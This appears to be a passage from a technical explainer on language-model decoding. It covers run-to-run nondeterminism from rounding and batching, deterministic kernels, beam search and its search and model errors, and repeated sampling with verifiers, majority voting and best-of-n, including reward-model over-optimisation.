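Most rounding differences don't change the output, because greedy decoding picks the same token as long as it stays the most probable. They can change it when the top two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model answered the same question under two hardware configurations. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word. From then on the contexts differed, and the induction argument no longer applied.

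Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words introducing Feynman's birthplace. The first difference came at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

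The researchers then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were identical. This strongly supports the batch-size explanation, because the replacement kernels still ran on a GPU with many threads and still rounded their results.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, also found that outputs agreed for a long stretch and then suddenly diverged. They ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again in changing batches, generating 512 tokens per request each time. The two outputs for a request commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, and some pairs matched throughout. After the first mismatch, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

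Longer outputs are therefore more likely to differ between runs. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making two runs diverge, a 200-token answer would differ about 18% of the time, while a 10,000-token reasoning trace would almost certainly differ. The real chance varies with how often the top candidate tokens have nearly equal probabilities, but the effect of length explains why the outputs of reasoning models are especially hard to reproduce.

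Outputs with different wording may still give the same final answer. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a server, the model's final answer changed on 33 of 1,319 grade-school math problems (2.5%).

Rounding differences also affect sampling at higher temperatures. They slightly move the boundaries between tokens on the line, so a draw that falls between a boundary's old and new positions selects a different token even with the same seed. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured these shifts in four models by running the same prompts alongside different sets of other prompts. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved most, by similar amounts across that range, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. Fu and colleagues infer that models with more near-certain tokens should be less affected. If so, the narrowing that post-training causes should make each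 token more repeatable, though reasoning models also write many more tokens, each of which could differ.

### Numerical precision

Yuan and colleagues tested how much the number format matters. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that uses 7 bits for a number's digits, giving between two and three decimal digits of precision. The 32-bit format FP32 uses 23 bits, giving about seven. The researchers ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, which combined two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes.

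The least stable model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations, and its output length had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. In FP32 both figures were zero. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning, the BF16 figures were only 1.71 points and about 211 tokens. The difference in length variation is partly due to the test's limits, which allowed reasoning models 32,768 tokens and the others 2,048. A 9.15-point difference in accuracy is fewer than three problems, but it is enough to change the ranking of two similar models.

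On a larger set of 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of the reasoning model's BF16 outputs differed somewhere between configurations, compared with 2.2% of its FP32 outputs. Thread scheduling isn't needed to explain these results, because changing the batch size or the number of GPUs is enough to change the order of addition.

Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of operations, which makes outputs exactly equal, but only for a given combination of hardware and software. FP32 lets the order vary but makes the resulting errors so small that they seldom change which token is chosen. It therefore also helps when someone repeats a test on different hardware, though it doesn't guarantee the same output. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. LayerCast, a compromise by Yuan and colleagues, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before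 each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of diverging outputs below 3.4%.

### The cost of exact repeatability

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't always divide work in the way that suits the batch size. In Thinking Machines' test, a job of 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds with the standard version of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. It took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel.

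SGLang, another open-source serving program, has a deterministic mode built on the same kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34% with the mode's two faster settings. In one test, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in the normal mode and only one in the deterministic mode.

SGLang also had to change how it samples, because the standard sampling function isn't repeatable when requests share a batch. The new function computes a random number u_i for each token in the vocabulary from the request's own seed, converts it to "Gumbel noise" and adds it to the logit. It then picks the token with the highest total:

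token = argmax_i [ z_i / T − log(−log u_i) ]

This rule selects each token with exactly its softmax probability, as the lookup on the line does. The request's random numbers no longer depend on which other requests are in the batch.

LLM-42, a system by Gond and colleagues, makes output repeatable for the requests that need it without slowing down every other request. It generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then recomputes them in groups of fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same. If the recomputed tokens match, the system releases them to the user. At the first mismatch, it keeps the recomputed token, discards everything after it and continues from there. Only requests that need exact repeatability go through this check. In SGLang, when one request out of 11 needed determinism, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens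 per second. With LLM-42, output was 911 tokens per second in the same test.

Other systems keep the fast kernels and control when they run. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to fixed sizes so the order of addition never changes. Detent finds the few settings through which the batch affects which kernel is chosen, and fixes them in advance.

| Method | Measured speed |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' kernels | 1.6 to 2.1 times the normal running time |
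| SGLang's deterministic mode | 34% slower on average (LMSYS); 24–36% lower throughput (Gond and colleagues) |
| LLM-42, one request in 11 deterministic | Within 3% of normal throughput |
| CoRun | 15–324% higher throughput than batch-invariant inference |
| Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token |

The figures come from different models, hardware and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the methods. On the larger models that Xin and colleagues tested, the built-in deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Some developers have designed for deterministic output from the start. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels for the whole model, with minimal loss of speed.

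The deterministic modes also fail in some cases. Qin and colleagues compared logits across different batches and ways of dividing a prompt, and between stored and freshly computed text. With Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four deterministic configurations they tried in vLLM and SGLang produced matching logits every time. With Gemma3-4B, all four produced mismatches in every type of comparison. A mismatch in the logits doesn't always change a token, but it means identical output is no longer guaranteed. vLLM's deterministic mode is still in beta, according to its *Batch Invariance* documentation.

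Exact repeatability matters most in reinforcement learning, where one program usually samples the answers and another recomputes their probabilities to update the weights. If the two programs compute different probabilities, the update treats the answers as coming from a slightly different model. In a Thinking Machines experiment on mathematics problems, the reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this difference. Training went smoothly when the probabilities matched bit for bit, but also when a standard statistical correction was used instead, so an exact match was not necessary.

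### Repeatability and search

None of these experiments bears on whether a model searches. Thinking Machines' 80 texts came from greedy decoding, which never had more than one text in hand during a run, and the variation arose from rounding. Making all 1,000 runs identical removed the variation without removing any search. Repeatability is a matter of whether the same inputs lead to the same output, while search is a matter of what the procedure does on the way there, so all four combinations exist:

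| | Same output every time, without a seed | Output varies, without a seed |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Beam search | Best of 100 random samples |
| Not search | Greedy decoding | One random sample |

The table assumes that repeating a calculation gives exactly the same result. Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step and drops the less probable ones, so it is a search even though it uses no random numbers. Fixing a seed makes the procedures in the right-hand column repeatable but doesn't change which rows they belong in.

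A single random sample fails the three-part test because there are no alternatives and the procedure doesn't use a score to choose what to keep. The probabilities affect how often each token comes up, but the draw determines which one is selected. In the four-token example, a draw of 0.45 selects the third token even though the fourth is more probable.

Greedy decoding also fails the test for search, even though it compares every token in the vocabulary, because entries in a table of probabilities aren't candidates. Like greedy decoding, SGLang's sampler picks the token with the highest score, but it adds noise to the scores first. It draws from the same distribution as the lookup on the line, which doesn't rank the tokens. If comparing next-token scores were enough for search, a single random sample would also be a search under one implementation and not the other, although no one could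 tell the two apart from their outputs.

The case for counting it is stronger when the whole answer is one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. The table of probabilities is then a scored list of complete answers, and greedy decoding returns the best of them. Calling this an exhaustive search over the options wouldn't be unreasonable. However, the network produces all the scores together, in one forward pass, before the program has generated any answer. A spam filter that gives an email a score for "spam" and another for "not spam" does the same thing, so this usage would make every classifier a search procedure. (Whether the network does something like a search while computing the scores is a separate question.)

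LLM-42 generates tokens with fast kernels, checks whether a fixed-order computation produces the same tokens, and goes back when they differ. This resembles a search, but the final text is always the one that the fixed-order computation would have produced, so the system corrects errors and doesn't choose between answers.

Trying many seeds and keeping the best result, however, is a search. Suppose a program runs a model on the number puzzle with seeds 1 to 100, checks each expression and returns one that makes 24. Each run is deterministic given its seed, but the whole procedure is the same non-adaptive search as drawing 100 expressions and checking them, with the seeds only numbering the candidates.

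If seed 57 gives a correct expression, anyone with the same setup can use that seed to get the same expression from a single sample. The rerun involves no search and doesn't show that 56 other seeds may have failed first. A search can also go unreported in published test results. A researcher who runs a model several times with random sampling and reports only the best score has searched over seeds, and that score will tend to overstate how well the model does on a typical run. Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting the average accuracy over several such runs, with error bars. Averaging isn't a search over seeds, because it uses every run's score.

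## Beam search for the most probable sequence

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, but the resulting sequence isn't always the most probable. Suppose a model gives two possible first tokens, A and B, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The most probable continuation after A has a probability of 0.4, and the most probable one after B has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a sequence of probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Starting with B would have led to a sequence of probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

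Beam search, which dates from speech recognition research in the 1970s, can avoid this mistake because it keeps several partial texts at once. The number it keeps, k, is the width of the beam. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, set out the procedure as follows:

1. Start with an empty text and a score of zero.
2. Extend each unfinished text in the beam by every token in the vocabulary, adding the logarithm of the new token's probability to the score.
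3. Keep the k texts with the highest scores, including any that have already ended, and drop the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the text with the highest score is a finished one, then return it.

Adding logarithms ranks texts in the same order as multiplying probabilities. In the example, a beam of two keeps both A (ln 0.6 ≈ −0.51) and B (ln 0.4 ≈ −0.92) after the first step. After the second step, the best text through A scores −1.43 and the best through B scores −1.02, so beam search returns the text through B, which has probability 0.36. Each step needs a forward pass for every unfinished text, so a beam of five takes about five times as much computation as greedy decoding, which is beam search with a beam of one.

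Beam search can still discard the start of the most probable sequence. If three first tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and their best continuations have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, a beam of width two drops the third token after the first step. It returns a sequence with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, although the best sequence starting with the third token has probability 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225.

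Every extra token also lowers a text's score, which puts long texts at a disadvantage. Many systems therefore use length normalisation, which divides the score by a power of the length:

score(y) = (1 / |y|^α) · Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1..y_{t-1})

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a range of 0.6 to 1 for α. At α = 1, the score is the average log-probability per token. A four-token text with a total log-probability of −4 then scores −1 and ranks below an eight-token text with a total of −6, which scores −0.75.

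Beam search passes the three-part test, since the probabilities of the partial texts decide which ones it keeps. It is also adaptive, because it never extends a text it has dropped. However, it scores texts by the model's own probability, so it looks for whatever training has already made most likely. On the number puzzle, it would look for the most probable expression, whether or not that expression makes 24. If the most probable expression is wrong, a wider beam only makes beam search more likely to return it.

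### Search errors and model errors

Beam search can return a bad text because of a search error or a model error. In a search error, the model gives another text a higher score, but the search misses it. In a model error, the highest-scoring text is itself bad. Widening the beam can correct search errors but not model errors. Telling them apart requires knowing which text has the highest score, and beam search isn't guaranteed to find it.

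Stahlberg and Byrne found a way to compute the most probable translation in machine translation. Their program first used beam search to get a complete translation. It then explored the tree of possible translations one branch at a time, abandoning any partial translation that scored below the best complete one so far. A text's score can only fall as the text grows, since the logarithm of a probability below one is negative, so the translation left at the end was certain to have the highest score. They ran this exact search on all 2,169 sentences of the WMT15 English–German test set, with a standard translation network of the time. The table also gives BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

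| Procedure | Missed the highest-scoring translation | Returned an empty translation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

Even at a width of 100, beam search missed the highest-scoring translation for 53.6% of sentences. These misses kept the system usable, because for over half the sentences the network gave its highest score to the empty translation, which contains only the end-of-text marker. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that such systems need just the right amount of search error, and called this highly unsatisfactory.

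The problem also appeared in a later general-purpose language model. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) ran exact search on LLaMA-7B with 1,000 prompts. With the base model, the empty output was the most probable for 70.7% of prompts. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned on instructions with full responses. Post-training therefore made this model error much rarer without removing it. Yoshida and colleagues couldn't run the test on the largest models available at the time.

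### Why an empty translation can score highest

Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. Their translation model gave the empty translation a log-probability of −7.91 (a probability of about 1 in 2,700). The most probable 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", had a log-probability of −9.60 (about 1 in 15,000). The empty translation was the most probable single output, even though a sampler would almost never return it.

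Acceptable translations of a sentence share the probability. A longer sentence has many more acceptable wordings, so each one gets less, but there is still only one empty translation. Yoshida and colleagues found that the empty translation was the most probable output more often for longer source sentences. Its probability also fell with length, but more slowly than the probabilities of individual non-empty translations.

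They also show that this can happen even when a model has learned its training distribution perfectly. Suppose a task has 20 equally good outputs, but a fraction ε of the training examples contains one of 10 bad outputs instead. A good output remains the most probable as long as ε is below 1/3. If there were 2^100 good outputs, as there might be for the abstract of a scientific paper, ε would have to be below 7.9 × 10^−30. One bad example in a trillion would then be enough to make a bad output the most probable, even though sampling would return a bad output only once in a trillion draws.

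Excluding the empty translation doesn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the highest-scoring ones were only slightly above that minimum. They infer a general bias towards short outputs. Length normalisation corrected the lengths, but exact search with it scored 36.4 BLEU on a subset of the sentences, slightly below the 37.0 from ordinary beam search with a beam of ten and no normalisation.

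### Why small beams work anyway

The algorithm partly explains why a wider beam can return an empty text. At the first step, beam search ranks the end marker against every possible opening token. If the end marker's probability is 1 in 2,700, five other tokens are probably more likely, so a beam of five drops it. A beam of 500 may keep it. The empty text is then finished and its score stays the same, while the scores of the unfinished texts keep falling, so the empty text can end up with the highest score.

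Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, give a more general account. They define the surprisal of a token as u_t = −log p(y_t | x, y_1..y_{t-1}), and look for the text that maximises

log p(y | x) − λ · Σ_t (u_t(y_t) − min u_t)²

where min u_t is the surprisal of the most probable token at that step. The penalty grows whenever a text uses a token much less likely than the best one available, as the empty translation does at its first step. When λ is very large, the exact solution is the greedy one. A version that scores sets of k texts gives beam search in the same way. Meister and colleagues connect this to the uniform information density hypothesis in psycholinguistics, which holds that speakers prefer to spread information evenly across a sentence.

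The theorem alone is weak evidence for this connection, because the penalty applies to any departure from what beam search would do. The experiments are more informative. On 1,000 test sentences, ordinary beam search's BLEU score fell from 36.4 at width 5 to 32.8 at width 100 and 14.7 at width 500. Penalties on surprisal kept it at about 36 even at width 500. However, the penalties that measured unevenness most directly were the least effective. Meister and colleagues suggest that this is because those penalties don't also discourage high surprisal, so the benefit may come more from avoiding very unlikely tokens than from evenness.

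### Tasks with one answer and tasks with many

If the problem arises because many good outputs share the probability, it should be milder in tasks with few good outputs. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, tested this by training the same kind of network for translation and for grammar correction. In grammar correction, beams wider than 10 made no search errors, and quality levelled off. The most probable correction had an average probability of 40%. In translation, quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then dropped sharply. Even a beam of 500 missed the highest-scoring translation for over 20% of sentences in every language pair.

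Word inflection is even more constrained, since a request such as the genitive plural of the German *Bruder* nearly always has one right answer. Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) found in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* that greedy decoding missed the highest-scoring form in under 1% of cases across 90 languages. The highest-scoring form was never empty with their Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. But a second kind of model, with only 56 training examples for the Zarma language, scored the empty string highest 81% of the time. Too little training data can evidently cause the same model error even when there is only one right answer.

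Model errors also occur in mathematics. *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (Welleck, West and colleagues, 2021) tested a network trained to integrate functions and checked each answer by differentiating it. For functions such as 88x^42, the top-ranked answer was wrong 45.5% of the time, but a list of 50 candidates always included a correct one. In the failed cases, the search had found a correct integral, but the model assigned a higher probability to a wrong one.

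### Probable text and good text

In open-ended writing, the most probable text is often unlike anything a person would write. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares this to tossing a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Over 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is all heads, with a chance of about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with ten tails is far less likely, but there are about 17 trillion of them, so a typical sequence has roughly ten tails. Similarly, a text made entirely of the most predictable words is atypical and carries little information.

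Untypical outputs can still be good. Yoshida and colleagues describe a collection of good 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A typical sample has about ten misspellings, while the most probable stories have none. Choosing the most probable output helps when outputs vary because of mistakes, but hurts when they vary because of legitimate choices about what to write.

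Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, measured the effect by having GPT-2 Large continue the openings of 5,000 web documents. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Human text had a perplexity of 12.4 under the model, while text from beam search with a width of 16 had 1.5. The beam search text also ended in a repeating loop 28.9% of the time, compared with 0.3% for human text. Each time the model repeated a phrase, it became more likely to repeat it again.

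The beam had found text far more probable than the human text, so a search error can't explain this result. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that good writing keeps including less predictable words because people avoid stating the obvious. They proposed top-p sampling instead. With p at 0.95, the sampled text had a perplexity of 13.1 and ended in loops 0.4% of the time. Conversational systems now generally sample with a temperature and top-p, and according to Aboulalaâ, beam search has disappeared from them.

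### Training probabilities to follow quality

Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, changed the model's probabilities and left the search alone. For each of 2,009 English sentences, they had GPT-4o mini write 16 translations into each target language, and a separate quality model graded them. They then trained a translation model to make its log-probabilities for those translations correlate with the grades q:

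loss = −correlation(log p(y | x), q(y | x)) + L_best

The second term, L_best, trains the model to imitate the translation with the highest grade. Before this training, beam search with a beam of five scored below best-of-10 sampling, where a quality model picks the output. After it, the same beam size matched best-of-100 sampling with far less computation. The automatic scores come from related quality models, which could make the same errors, but human judges also rated the calibrated model's version higher on 106 of 200 English–Chinese translations and lower on 32.

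The calibrated model also did better under best-of-N sampling, so the gain didn't come only from making beam search more effective. Training on the highest-graded translations alone had little effect, which suggests that the correlation term produced most of the gain. The search procedure and width were the same before and after training, so the training made it worthwhile to search for the most probable translation. Wu and colleagues moved into training some of the sampling and grading that best-of-100 repeats for every sentence.

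### Beam search in 2026

Beam search remains common practice in machine translation, according to *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza, 2026). They translated from English into 124 languages with NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, using beam widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7. Roughly half of the languages benefited from the widest beam. In a further analysis of 364 language pairs, a wider beam raised the probability of translations more, but their quality less, when the target language had less text on the web. One would expect this if the model's probabilities are a poorer guide to quality in languages where it had less training data.

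Aboulalaâ also considers beam search well suited to speech recognition and summarisation, where the input largely determines the output. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) adds that it does well when the length of the output is fairly predictable. Researchers also use beam search to study models. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) uses it to estimate how uncertain a model's answers are. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses it to measure how readily a model reproduces its training text almost word for word. The model's own probability is a suitable scorer for this last purpose because the aim is to find out which texts training has made likely.

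## Drawing many answers and choosing one

One way to use extra computation is to draw many complete answers to the same prompt independently and then pick one. This is simpler than beam search, which compares unfinished texts by their probability. A program can check whether an expression in the number puzzle makes 24, but few questions have such an easy check. Common substitutes are majority voting, which returns the most frequent final answer, and best-of-n sampling, which returns the answer that a reward model scores highest.

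Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, splits the chance of success into the chance of producing a correct answer and the chance of then picking it:

P(success) = P(a correct answer exists) × P(it is picked, given that it exists)

More samples make a correct answer more likely to exist, but they often do little to help a system pick it.

### The chance that at least one answer is correct

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

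pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has probability p = 0.05 of being correct, a single attempt usually fails, but 100 independent attempts include at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If p = 0, more attempts don't help, but p is exactly zero only if a decoding rule such as top-p sampling removes every correct answer. If p is one in a billion, even a million attempts have only a 0.1% chance of including a correct answer.

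Researchers don't know p, so they draw n samples and count the c correct ones. Putting c/n into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. The standard estimator instead considers every possible set of k samples from the n and computes the share that contains a correct one:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct answers among 10 samples and k = 3, 56 of the 120 possible sets contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 53.3%. Putting p = 0.2 into the formula gives 48.8%. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) traces both pass@k and this estimator to Chen and colleagues' 2021 work on code generation.

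Coverage is the average of pass@k over a set of problems. It depends on how difficulty varies between problems, as well as on the average p. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

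Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that uneven difficulty always lowers coverage in this way. If many problems are nearly impossible for the model, the unsolved share can shrink as slowly as k^−α, where k is the number of samples and a smaller α means more very hard problems. At α = 0.5, each halving of the unsolved share takes four times as many samples.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

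In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage on five tasks. Two Llama-3 models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, made 10,000 attempts at each problem in grade-school mathematics, MATH, formal proofs and programming contests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues. Its coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. The comparison favours repeated sampling, because the same tests identified successful attempts and graded them.

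Some of the weakest models improved most. Gemma-2B's coverage of the contest problems rose from 0.02% to 7.1%, and Pythia-160M's coverage of MATH rose from 0.27% to 57%. The MATH check compared only final answers, so some of Pythia's answers may have been correct by chance. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to grade-school problems and found valid reasoning in over 90%, but those solutions came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much stronger model.

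None of the eight Pythia models solved a single contest problem in 10,000 attempts, because p was too close to zero. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too little code.

### Recognising a correct answer

On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues also tried choosing one answer from the samples by majority vote, by reward model, and by a vote weighted with reward scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

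Newer studies have found the same gap with far fewer samples. In *ScaleDiag* (2026), models had to locate items on a computer screen. Eight samples raised the share of cases with at least one correct location by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points over greedy decoding, but picking the most central location changed accuracy by only −1.4 to +0.3 points. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 samples raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, while the accuracy of a learned selection method stayed at about 38%.

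A perfect verifier would close the gap, and a proof checker comes close for formal proofs. Test suites and model judges make mistakes, which Iyengar builds into a formula. Suppose a verifier accepts correct answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. It then accepts a given sample with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system returns a random accepted answer, its chance of being right after N samples is

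S_N = (τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, this approaches τp/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct. In the earlier example with p = 0.05, suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. The 100 samples still contain a correct answer 99.4% of the time, but the system returns one only 51% of the time, and drawing more samples cannot raise that figure. A system can therefore stop at the first accepted answer. Iyengar found that doing so on contest problems saved 5–25% of the computation without lowering the success rate.

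A verifier can accept a larger share of wrong answers when they come from a better model. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from the weak Vicuna-7B but 31% of those from GPT-4o, confirming a pattern that Stroebl and colleagues had reported. But GPT-4o also writes far more correct programs, so its accepted programs aren't necessarily less reliable.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, a third were accepted as correct by at least six of eight model judges. Using nine judge calls per answer instead of one changed the success rate on MATH-500 by −0.3 to +0.1 points. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same change added 4.8 points with 64 samples.

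### Majority voting

Majority voting over sampled reasoning, also called self-consistency, needs no verifier. It works well when correct attempts agree and wrong ones scatter. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.3 and no wrong answer has more than 0.1. With enough samples, the vote is almost always right, although most individual attempts are wrong. But if one wrong answer has probability 0.4, the vote almost always returns it, and a single sample would be right more often.

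As samples accumulate, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, so its accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of questions for which that answer is correct. Bay and Yearick measured this using 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at each of 500 MATH problems. Single attempts were right about 27% of the time. The vote reached 45% by about 64 samples and then barely moved, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, reached 88%. More than half of the problems the vote got right were ones the model got wrong in most of its attempts. Extra samples make the vote less accurate on questions whose most common answer is wrong, but accuracy over the whole benchmark didn't fall.

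It is doubtful that a majority vote is a search, because it scores answers only by how often they occur and never examines the answers themselves. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that reliable selection needs information beyond frequency, such as the result of running a program or checking a proof. If one expression in 100 makes 24, a program that checks them all will find it, while a vote will almost certainly discard it. Voting estimates the model's most probable final answer, adding up the probabilities of all the texts that lead to each answer. This resembles averaging repeated measurements, which few people would call a search. Voting is best treated as a borderline case that passes the test for search only because the test doesn't restrict where scores come from.

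### How far best-of-n moves the output

Best-of-n sampling uses a separate scorer, so it can return an answer that occurs only once. It still can't move far from the model's own distribution. The usual measure of this movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer that best-of-n might return, take the logarithm of its probability under best-of-n divided by its probability under ordinary sampling. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the answers best-of-n returns, and it satisfies

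KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. The derivation starts by ranking all possible answers by score. A random sample's position u in this ranking is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The highest of n positions has probability density n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the right-hand side.

For n = 100 the bound is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. Since e^3.6 is about 37, the answers that best-of-100 returns are, on geometric average, at most about 37 times likelier than under ordinary sampling. No single answer can become more than 100 times likelier, because it has to appear in one of the 100 draws. An answer with a one-in-a-billion chance under ordinary sampling therefore has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of being returned. Each doubling of n adds at most 0.69 nats, so the bound for 10,000 samples is only 8.2 nats.

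Many papers had treated the formula for the divergence as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely answers, best-of-n returns the better one almost every time as n grows. The divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, even though the formula's value keeps increasing. The formula is nearly exact when the same answer rarely appears twice among the samples.

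### Selecting too hard

A small divergence doesn't guarantee a better answer, because the reward model may be wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested this with a 6-billion-weight "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy models, picked the answer with the highest proxy score, and checked its gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

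R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score rises until d = α/2β and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Proxies trained on more comparisons gave higher gold scores and suffered less from this over-optimisation. Because the gold standard was itself a model, the experiment shows how selection exploits differences between two models, and it is only indirect evidence about human judgement.

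Picking from a larger pool favours both good answers and ones that the proxy overrates. Gao and colleagues show that if the errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, true quality would still rise with n, but more slowly. The observed fall therefore needs another explanation, such as a proxy that badly overrates certain unusual answers.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show how rare errors can do this. Let ε be the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error over the answers the model produces. An answer with probability 1/N can have an error of √N·ε while adding only ε² to the mean squared error. Such an answer hardly affects the reward model's measured accuracy, but N samples will probably include it, and best-of-N may then return it. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, their bound on how far best-of-N falls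 short of a good alternative policy is

C · log(1/ε) / N + √N · ε

C measures how rarely the model produces answers like those the alternative policy would give. Drawing more samples helps find those answers, which shrinks the term with C, but it also gives the reward model's errors more influence on the choice. At ε = 0.01, the error term is 0.1 for 100 samples and 1 for 10,000, where the bound guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-N actually gets worse as N grows.

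Best-of-N always chooses the highest-scoring of N sampled answers. An alternative method draws an answer at random, with a probability that increases with its score above a threshold, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. On grade-school mathematics, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the alternative's accuracy stayed essentially steady. The decline therefore comes from always choosing the highest-scoring answer, and drawing more samples doesn't have to cause it.

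Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, estimate how many candidates a noisy scorer can handle. If one correct candidate has a quality advantage of Δ over the others, and the scorer's noise has standard deviation σ, the limit is

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

This gives fewer than 3 candidates when Δ equals σ, but 91 when Δ is three times σ. The formula is too pessimistic for ordinary best-of-n, where a larger pool usually contains more correct answers. The scorer also mattered in their experiments, which selected reasoning steps from up to 16 candidates at a time. Scoring by the model's own perplexity left accuracy unchanged or lowered it by up to 5.4 points, while a process reward model raised it by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

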